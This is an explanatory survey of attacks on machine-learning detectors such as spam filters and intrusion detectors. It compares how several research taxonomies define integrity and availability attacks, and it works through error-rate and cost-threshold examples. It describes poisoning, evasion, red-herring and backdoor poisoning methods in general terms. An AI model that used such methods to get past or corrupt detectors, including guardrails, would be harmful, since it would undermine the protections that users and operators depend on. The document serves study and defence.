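# Integrity and availability attacks on machine-learning classifiers: false negatives, false positives and denial of service

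## Detectors, their two errors and what security asks of them

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. A machine-learning classifier learns its sorting rule from examples rather than having a programmer write it. Many security tools are detectors, which are classifiers with two categories, harmful and harmless. Examples include spam filters, virus scanners, intrusion detectors that watch network traffic, and guardrails that screen a language model's inputs and outputs.

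Attackers usually want to get something harmful past a detector or make it useless to the people who depend on it. An integrity attack is an attempt to get wrong answers that serve the attacker. An availability attack is an attempt to deny legitimate users a working, timely service. Researchers have drawn the line between the two differently.

A spam filter at a small building firm might have two new messages to sort. One is a fake bank notice with a link to a page that collects passwords. The other is a supplier's quotation that expires on Friday.

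If the filter lets the fake notice into the inbox, the person who opens it is affected. Usually the harm is small. Orfila, Carbo and Ribagorda, who treat spam filtering as a problem of weighing costs, put it at the trouble of recognising the message and deleting it. Sometimes, though, the person types in the password. If the filter misfiles the quotation instead, the firm misses a price it wanted and the supplier loses an order without learning why nobody replied. The firm may not notice either. *Measuring and marketing spam filter accuracy* (Virus Bulletin, 2005) points out that users don't see this mistake because filters quarantine or delete what they flag.

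### Scores and thresholds

Most detectors compute a score for each input and flag the input if the score reaches a threshold. SpamAssassin, an open-source mail filter, for example, checks each message against a set of rules, each worth some number of points. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*, the program adds up the points for every rule that applies and declares the message spam if the total equals or exceeds the required number. A learned classifier uses a threshold in the same way, but its score is often a probability between 0 and 1, which it computes from patterns in its training examples.

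The right threshold depends on whose mail is being filtered. SpamAssassin's default is 5 points, as listed in Apache SpamAssassin's template for user preferences. The manual, Apache SpamAssassin's *Mail SpamAssassin Conf*, describes this default as "quite aggressive" and suitable for a single user, but advises an internet provider to set something more like 8 or 10.

### The four outcomes

A positive is an input that the detector flags as harmful, and a negative is one that it passes as harmless. As with medical tests, "positive" here does not mean "good". *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) uses this convention, with the label 1 for malicious inputs and 0 for benign ones. *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, from a Google course for beginners, uses it for spam. Some systems reverse the convention. When face recognition controls a door, a positive is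 a match, and the door opens.

Each verdict can be right or wrong, which gives four outcomes:

- A true positive is a harmful input that the detector flags.
- A false negative is a harmful input that the detector passes, like the fake bank notice in the inbox.
- A false positive is a harmless input that the detector flags, like the quotation in the spam folder.
- A true negative is a harmless input that the detector passes.

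The table below gives invented counts for a filter that has sorted 10,000 messages, 7,000 of them spam and 3,000 legitimate. Each row shows the same filter's results on the same messages at a different threshold.

| Threshold | Spam flagged (true positives) | Spam passed (false negatives) | Legitimate mail flagged (false positives) | Legitimate mail passed (true negatives) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
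| 5 points | 6,860 | 140 | 30 | 2,970 |
| 8 points | 6,510 | 490 | 6 | 2,994 |
| 10 points | 5,950 | 1,050 | 3 | 2,997 |

Two rates summarise a row. The detection rate, also called the hit rate, true positive rate or recall, is the share of harmful inputs that the detector flags. It equals true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false negatives. At a threshold of 5 points it is 6,860 / 7,000, or 98%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags. It equals false positives divided by the sum of false positives and true negatives. At 5 points it is 30 / 3,000, or 1%.

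Raising the threshold from 5 to 8 lowers the false positive rate from 1% to 0.2% and the detection rate from 98% to 93%. Every message keeps its score, and the verdict changes only for the 374 messages that scored at least 5 but less than 8. The filter now passes all of these, of which 24 are legitimate and 350 are spam. Raising the threshold again to 10 lets through 3 more legitimate messages and 560 more pieces of spam.

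Raising a detector's threshold can only turn flags into passes, so it can remove false positives and add false negatives, but not the reverse. Lowering it has the opposite effect. To reduce both errors at once, the designer has to improve the scores so that those of harmful and harmless inputs overlap less.

### Choosing between the errors

Whether a trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does. Orfila and his co-authors write *L* for the harm from a spam message that gets through and *C* for the harm from a legitimate message that the filter flags. The move from 5 to 8 points in the table is worthwhile when 24*C* is greater than 350*L*, which means that losing a real message must be at least about 15 times as bad as receiving a piece of spam. The move from 8 to 10 is worthwhile only if it is at least about 187 times as bad.

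*C* also depends on what the filter does with the messages it flags. A false positive only delays a legitimate message if flagged mail goes to a folder that the recipient checks every day, but the message is lost if the filter deletes flagged mail automatically. SpamAssassin's manual advises against automatic deletion because users will complain, and suggests deleting only messages with very high scores.

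Which error is worse depends on the application. For ordinary email, jmason.ie's *SpamAssassin 'required_score' Thresholds and Accuracy* plots both error rates of SpamAssassin 3.2.0 against the threshold. It advises picking a point where false positives are much rarer than false negatives, because most people find a false positive much more serious. For a virus scanner on a hospital's network, missing one infected file could reasonably be considered much worse than a false alarm.

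Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, does not distinguish between the two errors. In the table it falls from 98.3% at 5 points to 89.5% at 10, even though the filter loses ten times as much legitimate mail at 5 points. Virus Bulletin makes the same complaint about filter marketing, also with 7,000 spam messages and 3,000 legitimate ones. A product that catches all the spam but loses 73 legitimate messages is 99.27% accurate, and so is one that loses only 3 legitimate messages but lets 70 spam messages through. From the percentage alone, a buyer cannot tell a filter that loses nearly 1 legitimate message in 40 from one that loses 1 in 1,000. Google accepts accuracy as a coarse measure when the two classes are similar in size, but in security they often are not.

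The share of flags that are correct also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all inputs that are harmful. The base rate was 70% in the table. Suppose it were 0.01%, a figure from the warning in Google's course against automatically flagging every message that a model considers at least 50% likely to be spam. With the same detection rate of 98% and false positive rate of 1%, a filter that receives a million messages would flag 98 of the 100 spam messages and 9,999 of the 999,900 legitimate ones. Only about one flag in a hundred would be correct, so anyone reading the flagged messages would conclude that the filter is broken, even though neither rate has changed.

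Real filters can do better than the invented one. In *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*, Cormack and Lynam ran eleven variants of six open-source filters on the 49,086 messages that one person received between August 2003 and March 2004, in order of arrival. They concluded that content-based filters could remove 98% of spam while losing 0.1% of legitimate mail, and that the lost messages may tend to be less critical. These rates illustrate the scale of the two errors, but they come from one person's mail more than twenty years ago and don't predict how any current filter will perform.

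### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Every detector makes some of these errors without an attacker. They become a security matter when someone causes them on purpose. The three classical goals of computer security describe what such a person might damage, and the U.S. Code's *Definitions* sets them out for federal agencies.

Confidentiality means keeping information, including personal data and trade secrets, from people who are not authorized to see it. Extracting training data from a model violates confidentiality, though Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that machine-learning researchers tend to classify such attacks under "privacy". The discussion below does not cover confidentiality.

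The statute defines integrity as guarding information against improper modification or destruction. *An Introduction to Information Security* (Nieles, Dempsey and Pillitteri, 2017) also distinguishes data integrity, which holds when nobody has altered the data without authority, from system integrity, which holds when the system does its intended job unimpaired and free from unauthorised manipulation. The second sense fits a detector better, because a spam filter that passes the fake bank notice has failed at its job even if every file on its disk is intact.

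Availability means timely and reliable access to information and the ability to use it. A mail server is unavailable if it is switched off or, for the people waiting, if it takes six hours to deliver each message.

Barreno and colleagues restate integrity and availability as goals for a classifier used in security. The integrity goal is to prevent attackers from reaching the system's assets, and the availability goal is to prevent them from interfering with normal operation. A false negative affects integrity because harmful input has reached what the detector was protecting. False positives tend to affect availability because the detector turns legitimate users away. In the paper's examples, a virus writer wants the virus to pass the scanner, while an unscrupulous merchant might want a rival's intrusion detector to mistake customers for intruders and block them. Users who notice the errors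 may lose confidence in the detector and abandon it, but Barreno and colleagues think the risks can be greater if users do not notice.

### Training time and deployment time

An attacker can target a detector in either of two stages, which Vassilev and colleagues call training and deployment. During training, developers give the learning algorithm a large set of examples, such as old messages labeled "spam" or "not spam", and the algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. During deployment, the model scores new, unlabeled inputs. The stages can alternate, because many filters retrain from time to time on recently received mail.

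In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes with training by corrupting the examples, their labels or the model's internal numbers, so that the finished model makes mistakes. Suppose someone sends the building firm many junk messages full of words like "quotation" and "delivery". If those messages enter the next round of training with the label "spam", the filter may learn to treat those words as signs of spam and give the supplier's real quotation a higher score than it should. An attacker can also poison the filter so that a particular piece of spam scores low.

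In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input and leaves the model unchanged. For example, a spammer whose message scores 9 against a filter's threshold of 5 might misspell the telltale words or add innocent ones until the score falls below 5, while keeping the link working. Evading a detector usually means getting a harmful input past it, but an attacker with a different aim could alter an input so that the detector wrongly flags it.

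An attacker can mount either kind of attack without breaking into the system. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, observe that someone who alters an input submits it through the same channel as any legitimate user and needs no special privileges. They say the same of poisoning when a system learns from what its users send. A spam filter, for example, has to accept mail from strangers, and if it also learns from that mail, strangers can influence its training.

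Both attacks exploit an assumption that many learning methods share, that the inputs a model meets in use come from the same distribution as its training examples. If that holds, a low error rate on the training examples is a fair guide to the error rate later. Barreno and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls some of the training data, or some of the inputs the model judges in use, can easily break the assumption. An evasive message does its harm when it arrives, but a poisoned example can sit in the training set for weeks before a retrained filter starts to lose the firm's quotations.

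## How integrity and availability attacks have been defined

Much of the vocabulary for attacks on learning systems comes from a group at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues sorted attacks along three axes. Barreno and colleagues published a longer version in 2010 with some definitions changed. Later authors mostly kept the axes but changed the definitions again, so "availability attack" can mean different things in different papers.

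The first axis is influence. Causative attacks, such as poisoning, change what the classifier learns through its training data, while exploratory attacks, such as evasion, work on the trained classifier. The second axis is the security violation, which is either integrity or availability. The third is specificity, which ranges from targeted attacks on one or a few inputs to indiscriminate attacks on a broad class. An indiscriminate attacker will accept "any false negative", in the 2006 paper's words.

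### The eight classes in a spam filter

Two options on each axis give eight classes. Barreno and colleagues illustrate them with a spam filter that learns from the words in messages.

| Class | Targeted version | Indiscriminate version |
|---|---|---|
| Causative integrity | Train the filter to miss one particular spam message | Train the filter to miss at least one of many variants of a spam message |
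| Causative availability | Train the filter to block one legitimate message | Train the filter to block a large share of legitimate mail |
| Exploratory integrity | Disguise one chosen spam message | Disguise many spam messages and use whichever gets through |
| Exploratory availability | Flood one person's inbox with unwanted replies | Flood any of several inboxes, for example at one organisation |

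The causative integrity attack depends on a filter that retrains on recent mail. Before a campaign starts, the spammer sends harmless messages built from the words of the planned spam. In the paper's example, the sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" becomes "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both use the same nine words, so a filter that only checks which words appear cannot distinguish them. Once it has learned to treat the second message as harmless, it is likely to pass the first. The attack fails if the filter doesn't retrain in time, and it is harder with words like "Viagra" that are already strong signs of spam.

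A causative availability attack trains the filter to block legitimate messages, just as the junk mail could make the building firm's filter block its supplier's quotations. The attacker has to get the junk into the training set, but Barreno and colleagues consider this realistic because many filters train on every message available.

An exploratory integrity attack is ordinary evasion, as when a spammer disguises messages to get them past a filter. The attack works best if the spammer can find out which messages got through. Disguise is worthwhile only up to a point, because a garbled advertisement sells less. A spammer who tries many disguises may also stand out by the number of attempts.

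In one exploratory availability attack, the attacker sends a large spam campaign with the victim's address in the "From" line. The victim then receives bounce messages for addresses that don't exist, automatic holiday replies and angry demands to stop. With enough of these in the inbox, finding a real message takes more effort than it is worth. Some filters block bounces, so the campaign may have to be large enough for the holiday replies and complaints alone to make real messages too hard to find.

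In this last attack, the filter correctly passes the bounces and complaints, which are not spam. The flood would work just as well against someone with no spam filter. The example still meets the 2010 definition of an availability attack, which is one that causes denial of service "usually via false positives", because "usually" allows other means. It fits less well with the same list's description of exploratory attacks as ones that exploit misclassifications, because the filter misclassifies nothing.

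Barreno and colleagues suggest two other exploratory availability attacks that don't depend on misclassification. An attacker could send real intrusions that appear to come from a legitimate computer. A system that blocks the sources of intrusions would detect them correctly but block the legitimate computer. An attacker could also delay everyone's mail by sending many emails with images to a filter that analyses them, because analysing images takes much longer than analysing text.

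### Definitions that count errors

The Berkeley papers define integrity attacks the same way, as attacks that get harmful inputs through as false negatives, but they define availability attacks differently. In the 2006 paper, an availability attack causes so many errors, "both false negatives and false positives", that the system becomes effectively unusable. The 2010 paper drops the requirement of mass errors and ties availability mainly to false positives. It also expresses the distinction between integrity and availability attacks through the costs of the two types of error.

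The change matters most for small attacks. If an attacker makes the filter block a single quotation, that is a targeted availability attack under the 2010 definition but probably not under the 2006 wording, since a filter that has made one extra mistake is still usable. The 2006 table of attacks softens the requirement slightly by allowing for a targeted attack that makes the system unusable for just one person or service.

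Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, returned to the 2006 wording almost exactly and added privacy as a third kind of violation. But when they explain the list, they describe an availability violation as a denial of service in which the filter wrongly blocks harmless inputs, and they leave out false negatives. They also use the term more loosely than their definition allows, because they call one of their attacks on the SpamBayes filter a causative availability attack even though it blocks only a single chosen message.

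Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, also define an availability attack as one that causes many errors, both false negatives and false positives, but the errors only have to compromise normal operation, for example by denying legitimate users their resources. In their example, an attacker targets a detector of malicious PDF files by adding malware to its training data that shares features with harmless files, and the detector learns to flag the harmless ones. They call the attack targeted if the attacker wants the detector to misclassify a particular set of harmless files, so they too use "availability attack" for damage well short of ruining the whole detector.

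Kloft and Laskov (2010) give the simplest definitions in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. An integrity attack tries to raise the false negative rate at deployment, and an availability attack tries to raise the false positive rate. They present these as the terms of the 2006 paper, although that paper counts both errors towards availability. These effects are easy to measure because anyone with a set of correctly labeled inputs can compute both rates before and after an attack. However, the definitions don't place an attack that raises both rates in a single category, and they don't cover attacks that only slow the detector.

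### Definitions based on access and outputs

Other definitions begin with what the attacker gains or the users lose. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) defines an integrity violation as one that gives the adversary access to the service or resource that the classifier protects, and an availability violation as one that denies legitimate users that access. The paper then relates these violations to classification errors. Integrity violations result in malicious inputs passing as legitimate, while availability violations can also cause the classifier to flag legitimate inputs as malicious.

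This definition, based on access, has the advantage of not depending on which class counts as positive. When face recognition controls a door and a positive is a match, admitting an impostor is a false positive and locking out an employee is a false negative. A definition that equates integrity violations with false negatives would get both cases backwards unless someone first relabeled the classes. Under the access definition, admitting the impostor violates integrity and locking out the employee violates availability, however the classes are labeled. It can be hard, though, to decide what counts as losing access. For example, a message delayed by six hours still arrives, but the supplier's offer in it may have expired.

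The survey *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) applies the classical triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability to machine learning and adds privacy as a fourth property. In an integrity attack, the adversary induces outputs or behavior they choose. In an availability attack, the adversary tries to prevent access to meaningful outputs or the system's features, which can mean reducing output quality, the system's speed or people's access to it.

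Availability has been called "ill defined for a model in isolation". A trained model is a function that turns inputs into outputs. Whether users get those outputs in time depends on the computers that run the model and the number of people using it, so availability is a property of the whole system. Integrity applies to both the model and the system, because a model can give a wrong answer whether or not anyone is using it.

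Papernot and colleagues acknowledge that integrity and availability attacks are closely related in goal and method, and the two overlap in their classification. They list reducing a model's confidence under both headings. They discuss poisoning that lowers a classifier's accuracy under integrity, even though reduced quality is one of their marks of an availability attack. One of their examples of denial of service is an image that makes a self-driving car stop on a motorway and block the traffic behind it, even though the attacker has chosen the output, which is their test for integrity.

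They say that an attempt to induce false positives in face recognition threatens the integrity of authentication. This probably doesn't conflict with the Berkeley papers, though it appears to. If a positive is a match, a false positive lets the wrong person in. In the terms used for spam filters, this is a harmful input that passes as harmless, so it would also be an integrity attack under the Berkeley definition.

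### The NIST definitions

Vassilev and colleagues wrote their taxonomy for the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), partly to give different research communities a common language. They define an availability breakdown, much as the U.S. Code does, as deliberate interference that disrupts other users' timely and reliable access to a system's services. An integrity violation forces the system to "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce predictions that align with the adversary's objective.

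The integrity definition does not specify whether the wrong prediction is a false positive or a false negative. Suppose a rival finds a way to make a trained filter flag the supplier's quotation. The filter has misperformed and made the prediction the rival wanted, so the case can count as an integrity violation. Vassilev and colleagues also list evasion under integrity. Classifying the case this way is an interpretation of their text, and the availability definition could also apply if the rival blocked so many messages that people could no longer rely on the mail service.

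The NIST scheme categorizes poisoning attacks partly by the breadth of the damage. Availability poisoning typically degrades the model on all inputs. Targeted poisoning changes its predictions for a few chosen inputs, and backdoor poisoning teaches it to misclassify inputs that contain a particular pattern. The scheme counts targeted and backdoor poisoning as integrity violations. Barreno and colleagues treat specificity and security violation as independent, so in their scheme training a filter to block one legitimate message is a targeted availability attack. In the NIST scheme, the same attack appears to be targeted poisoning, and therefore an integrity violation.

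One NIST example doesn't fit this pattern. Some detectors that protect industrial control systems retrain on data from the running plant. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining so that the detector later misses real attacks. These misses are false negatives, yet Vassilev and colleagues discuss the attack under availability poisoning. Huang and colleagues describe a similar attack on a network detector, in which the attacker adds traffic during training to hide a later denial-of-service attack. They call it an integrity attack because the attacker aims to raise the detector's false negative rate.

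### Five attacks under five definitions

The table below applies five of these definitions to the same five attacks on a mail filter. In the second attack, the attacker gets the filter to flag one legitimate message after training has finished. Most entries are inferences from the wording of the definitions, and the column for Huang and colleagues follows the strict wording of their list.

| Attack | Barreno and colleagues (2010) | Huang and colleagues (2011) | Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) | Papernot and colleagues (2016) | Vassilev and colleagues (2025) |
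|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised spam gets through | Integrity | Integrity | Integrity | Integrity | Integrity |
| The filter flags one harmless message | Availability | Neither | Availability | Integrity | Integrity |
| Poisoning ruins overall accuracy | Availability, if it causes denial of service | Availability | Availability if users lose mail; also integrity if the attacker's spam gets in | Availability by definition, but discussed under integrity | Availability |
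| An input slows the model down | Availability, if it causes denial of service | Neither | Availability, if the delay denies access | Availability | Availability |
| A flood of correctly classified mail | Availability | Neither | Availability, if the inbox becomes unusable | Availability of the system | Probably outside the taxonomy |

Disguised spam is the only example on which the definitions agree. They all count it as an integrity attack because it causes a false negative, gives the attacker access to the inbox, and produces the output the attacker wanted.

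The definitions differ on how to classify an attack that gets a single legitimate message flagged. The flag is a false positive that keeps the message from its reader, which suggests an availability attack, but it is also a wrong output that the attacker chose, which suggests an integrity attack. The strict wording of Huang and colleagues excludes it from both categories, although their explanatory paragraph would make it an availability violation. Two people counting attacks by category in the same papers could therefore get different totals if they use different definitions.

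Poisoning that ruins a spam filter's accuracy is uncertain to classify because the filter both loses real mail and lets spam in. If the attacker is a rival who sends no spam and only wants the firm to miss its orders, this is only an availability attack under the definition in Biggio, Fumera and Roli. If the attacker is a spammer, the same damage also lets their spam into the inbox, though the filter's error rates could be identical in both cases.

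A definition that counts errors misses attacks that only slow a model down, since the model can still give the right answer every time. The 2006 paper mentions denial of service as one possible goal of an attack on a learner, but it defines both integrity and availability by classification errors. The NIST taxonomy has a separate category under availability, the energy-latency attack, for inputs that drive up a model's computing time or energy use.

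A flood of ordinary mail is a borderline case. Barreno and colleagues include it, and say that almost any denial-of-service attack on a system without machine learning would belong in the same class. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks that more closely resemble traditional cybersecurity attacks, including those on the platforms that run AI systems, to other taxonomies. The flood seems to be one of these, although it would fit their definition of an availability breakdown if it made the mail filter too slow to use.

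### Two meanings of "red herring"

The names of individual attacks can be just as unreliable. Barreno and colleagues use "red herring" for an attack on Polygraph, a program that learns to recognise computer worms and viruses whose code keeps changing. The attacker puts the same irrelevant features into every malicious sample that Polygraph trains on, so Polygraph learns to require those features before it classifies a program as malicious. The attacker then leaves them out of the next malicious program, which goes undetected. This is a causative integrity attack that produces false negatives. Huang and colleagues use the name in the same way.

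Kloft and Laskov use "red herring" for an attack that sends junk data to set off false alarms. They classify it as an exploratory availability attack, and elsewhere in the paper they explain the motive, which is that the operator may turn the detector off after enough false alarms. The same name is also used for an attack that corrupts the training data, which differs from this one in both influence and security violation. The name alone therefore doesn't tell a reader which attack is meant, and the two need different defences. Checking the training samples would help against corrupted training data but not against junk sent to a detector that has already been trained.

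### Mechanism first, then consequence

To avoid these ambiguities, the discussion below describes each attack by its mechanism and then its consequence, as in "poisoning that makes the filter block harmless mail". The term "availability attack" alone could mean that, or an attack that slows the model or fills the inbox.

The terms "integrity" and "availability", in the broad senses given at the start, are still useful for describing an attack's consequences, and one attack can affect both. If a rival gets the filter to flag the supplier's quotation, the mechanism is an induced false positive, meaning one that someone causes on purpose. The attack compromises integrity because the wrong verdict serves the rival, and availability because the firm loses a message it needed.

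## Why the distinction is clearest in binary classification

When a detector has only two outputs, integrity and availability attacks cause different errors. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, attackers violate integrity if malware goes undetected and availability if the detector mistakes benign files for malware. The distinction is clear because each verdict leads to one action.

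The building firm's mail filter can make only two mistakes. It can deliver a harmful message, which is a false negative and harms integrity, or send a harmless one to the spam folder, which is a false positive and harms availability. Anyone who knows whether a misclassified message was harmful therefore knows which security goal was compromised.

In some systems, a verdict does not lead directly to action. Barreno and colleagues distinguish intrusion detection systems, which identify compromised computers, from intrusion prevention systems, which also act to stop the intrusion. A prevention system that flags a customer's connection by mistake cuts off the customer's access, while a detection system that makes the same mistake leaves the customer connected and gives the security staff a false alarm to investigate. One such alarm hardly affects availability, so Xiong, Buffett and colleagues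 (2021), in *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development*, associate availability violations with an "overload" of false positives, so many that the staff ignore the alerts or normal operation breaks down.

### The cost of each error

Barreno and colleagues express the same argument mathematically, as a game between an attacker and a defender. They write x for an input and y for its true label, which is 1 if the input is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. The trained classifier is f, and f(x) is the label it assigns to x. The function C(x, f(x), y) gives the defender's cost for that classification.

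In the exploratory version of the game, the defender first chooses a learning algorithm. The attacker then chooses a procedure for producing the inputs that the classifier will meet in use, and can base it on whatever is known about the training data and the classifier. After training, the classifier judges a set of inputs, E, that comes from the attacker's procedure. The result of the game is the total cost:

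total cost = Σ C(x, f(x), y), summed over every (x, y) in E

The causative version has the same total, but the attacker also chooses a procedure that affects the training data and so influences f. For simplicity, Barreno and colleagues assume that whatever harms the defender benefits the attacker to a similar degree, though they say their arguments extend to other cost functions.

If correct verdicts cost nothing and all messages matter equally, only two costs remain:

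| | Harmless input (y = 0) | Harmful input (y = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier passes it (f(x) = 0) | 0 | C_FN |
| Classifier flags it (f(x) = 1) | C_FP | 0 |

An attacker who benefits from false negatives is attacking integrity, so C_FN is high. An attacker who benefits from false positives is attacking availability, so C_FP is high. For example, with a threshold of 5 points, the invented filter that sorted 10,000 messages passed 140 spam messages and flagged 30 legitimate ones. A spammer who gains one unit from each delivered spam message, and nothing from lost mail, scores 140. A rival who gains one unit from each lost legitimate message scores 30. If the firm raises the threshold to 8 points, the spammer's score rises to 490 and the rival's falls to 6, so the filter becomes less secure against the spammer but more secure against the rival.

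The game also represents specificity, by letting the cost vary with x. A rival who only wants to block the supplier's quotation gives that one message a high cost and every other message a cost of zero. An indiscriminate attacker spreads the cost over many messages.

An attack that only slows the filter down adds nothing to either error cost, so to account for it the defender would have to assign a cost to correct verdicts too. The general form of the function allows this, but the simple table above does not.

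### The threshold that costs least

The two costs also determine where a defender should set the threshold. Suppose the filter estimates that a message has probability p of being harmful. If the filter passes the message, the expected cost is p × C_FN. If the filter flags it, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Flagging is the better choice, or at least no worse, when

(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

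Adding p × C_FP to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 0.01, and the filter should flag any message with at least a 1% chance of being harmful. If a false alarm is 99 times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 0.99. Only the ratio matters, so the firm can measure its losses in either dollars or hours of work.

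Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general rule that includes the costs and benefits of correct verdicts. In one of his examples, a bank approves or refuses card payments. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, while approving a legitimate one earns it 2%. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the equivalent of $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $20 payment if the probability of fraud is at least about 34%, and a $1,000 payment if it is at least about 4%. As Elkan points out, it can be rational to refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate.

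The rule works only if p is accurate, and the right p depends on the base rate. Suppose developers train a filter on equal amounts of spam and legitimate mail, and it gives a message a 99% chance of being spam, or odds of 99 to 1. In an inbox where only one message in 10,000 is spam, the odds for the same message are 99 to 9,999, a probability of slightly under 1%. Even a filter with a threshold of 0.01 should let it through. Elkan proves a formula for this correction, assuming that the proportions of the two classes have changed but the messages within each class look the same as before.

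An attacker can reword spam so that the filter estimates a low probability of harm for a message that is certainly harmful. The filter then passes the message, even though its threshold is right for ordinary mail. The threshold also affects how far an attacker has to move the estimated probability. If the filter blocks messages at 1% or above, a spammer has to bring the estimate below 1%, but someone who wants a legitimate message blocked only has to raise it to 1%.

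### Rare attacks and frequent false alarms

A small change in one error rate can do more damage than a large change in the other if one class is much bigger. Suppose a filter receives a million messages, of which 100 are harmful. It detects 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The table below compares the filter's results without an attack to its results under two attacks, one that cuts the detection rate to 50% and one that raises the false positive rate to 1%.

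| | No attack | Detection rate falls to 50% | False positive rate rises to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages flagged | 95 | 50 | 95 |
| Harmful messages passed | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| Harmless messages flagged | About 1,000 | About 1,000 | About 10,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 8.7% | 4.8% | 0.9% |

The attack on detection lowers the detection rate by 45 percentage points and causes 45 more misses. The attack on false positives raises the false positive rate by only 0.9 points but causes about 9,000 more false alarms. The two attacks do equal damage if a miss is 200 times as harmful as a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as harmful, the extra false alarms do about twice as much damage as the extra misses. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful, perhaps because a single stolen password would expose the firm's bank account, the extra misses do five times as much damage as the extra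 false alarms.

The comparison would change greatly if half of the million messages in the inbox were harmful. The same drop in detection would then cause 225,000 more misses, while the same rise in the false positive rate would cause only 4,500 more false alarms. These figures don't measure how hard either attack would be to carry out.

The base rate is a familiar problem in intrusion detection, even when nobody is attacking the detector. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small computer installation that logs a million records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so one record in 50,000 would show an intrusion. For two thirds of its alarms to be correct, a detector that caught every one of those records could wrongly flag only about one harmless record in 100,000. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000,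 only about 2% of its alarms would be correct, and Axelsson thought that by then nobody would care when the alarm went off.

The detection rate affects the share of correct alarms much less than the false alarm rate does. With one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, 66% of alarms are correct if the detector catches every intrusive record, and 58% are correct if it catches only 70% of them. Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor for an intrusion detector is its ability to suppress false alarms. He based this partly on assumed frequencies, which he described as subjective. He also relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, because nobody had yet run such experiments in computer security.

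His argument is about whether people can trust an alarm and doesn't measure the harm from intrusions that raise none. Evasion may barely change figures of this kind. In the mail example, the attack on detection puts ten times as many harmful messages in the inbox, but the share of passed mail that is harmless only falls from 99.9995% to 99.995%.

The problem persists. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated the systems of a large technology company, which logged about 415,000 events a day. Matching single events against 29 known attack patterns found 73% of the attacks but produced 4,640 false positives a day. If analysts could handle no more than 100 false positives, it found only 1%. The simulated company had better logging than most real ones, so these results may be optimistic.

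### More than two classes

With more than two classes, a mistake no longer corresponds to one security goal. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017) describes an attack that used camouflage art on a stop sign to make a traffic-sign classifier label it as an 80 km/h speed limit. The classifier did so in 12 of the 15 combinations of distance and angle tested, or 80%. It classified the sign correctly in two of the others and as "keep right" in one.

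A classifier might label a stop sign as "speed limit 80". Neither sign is harmful in the way that spam is, so the mistake is neither a false negative nor a false positive in the sense used for detectors. If errors are counted separately for each sign, the mistake is a false negative for "stop", because the classifier missed a stop sign, and a false positive for "speed limit 80", because it reported a sign that wasn't there. Every wrong label in a system with many classes counts as both errors in this way, so counting them cannot show whether an attacker has violated integrity or availability.

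With more than two classes, the consequences of an error depend on both the true label and the wrong one. A car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign may drive into a junction, while one that mistakes a speed limit sign for a stop sign may block the road behind it. Ten kinds of sign give 90 combinations of true label and wrong label, and each can have different consequences. The function C(x, f(x), y) can still assign a value to each error, but there is no obvious way to divide the 90 combinations between integrity and availability.

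Newer attacks also produce various wrong labels. In digital simulations for *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), researchers added the light of a 30 cm infrared display to images of a stop sign and a German 30 km/h sign. The most common wrong labels included "speed limit 50", "no passing" and "priority road". A driver or self-driving car would respond differently to each.

Barreno and colleagues left systems with more than two classes to future work. They said that extending the analysis of errors to such systems was "not straightforward" and that most systems make one basic distinction in practice. Their example is SpamBayes, which compares each message's score with two thresholds and labels the message spam, legitimate or "unsure". They group "unsure" with legitimate mail because the user will see both.

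This grouping depends on how users handle unsure messages. If SpamBayes moves the supplier's quotation from "legitimate" to "unsure", there is no false positive by this count. But if the firm checks its unsure messages only on Mondays, it will miss the Friday deadline. Barreno and colleagues plotted both the share of legitimate mail labeled spam in their own attacks on SpamBayes and the larger share labeled either spam or unsure.

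A detector with two outputs can hide similar differences. Axelsson noted that intrusion detection is really a problem with many values, because some types of intrusion are harder to detect than others. A detection rate of 95% could mean that a detector misses 5% of every type, or that it never catches one rare type.

*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea of error specificity to describe attacks on systems with many classes. An attack is error-generic if the attacker accepts any wrong label, and error-specific if the attacker wants a particular one. With two classes, choosing which input to attack also determines the error, because each input has only one wrong label. If a classifier distinguishes ten kinds of road sign, an attacker who has chosen the stop sign still has nine wrong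 labels to choose from.

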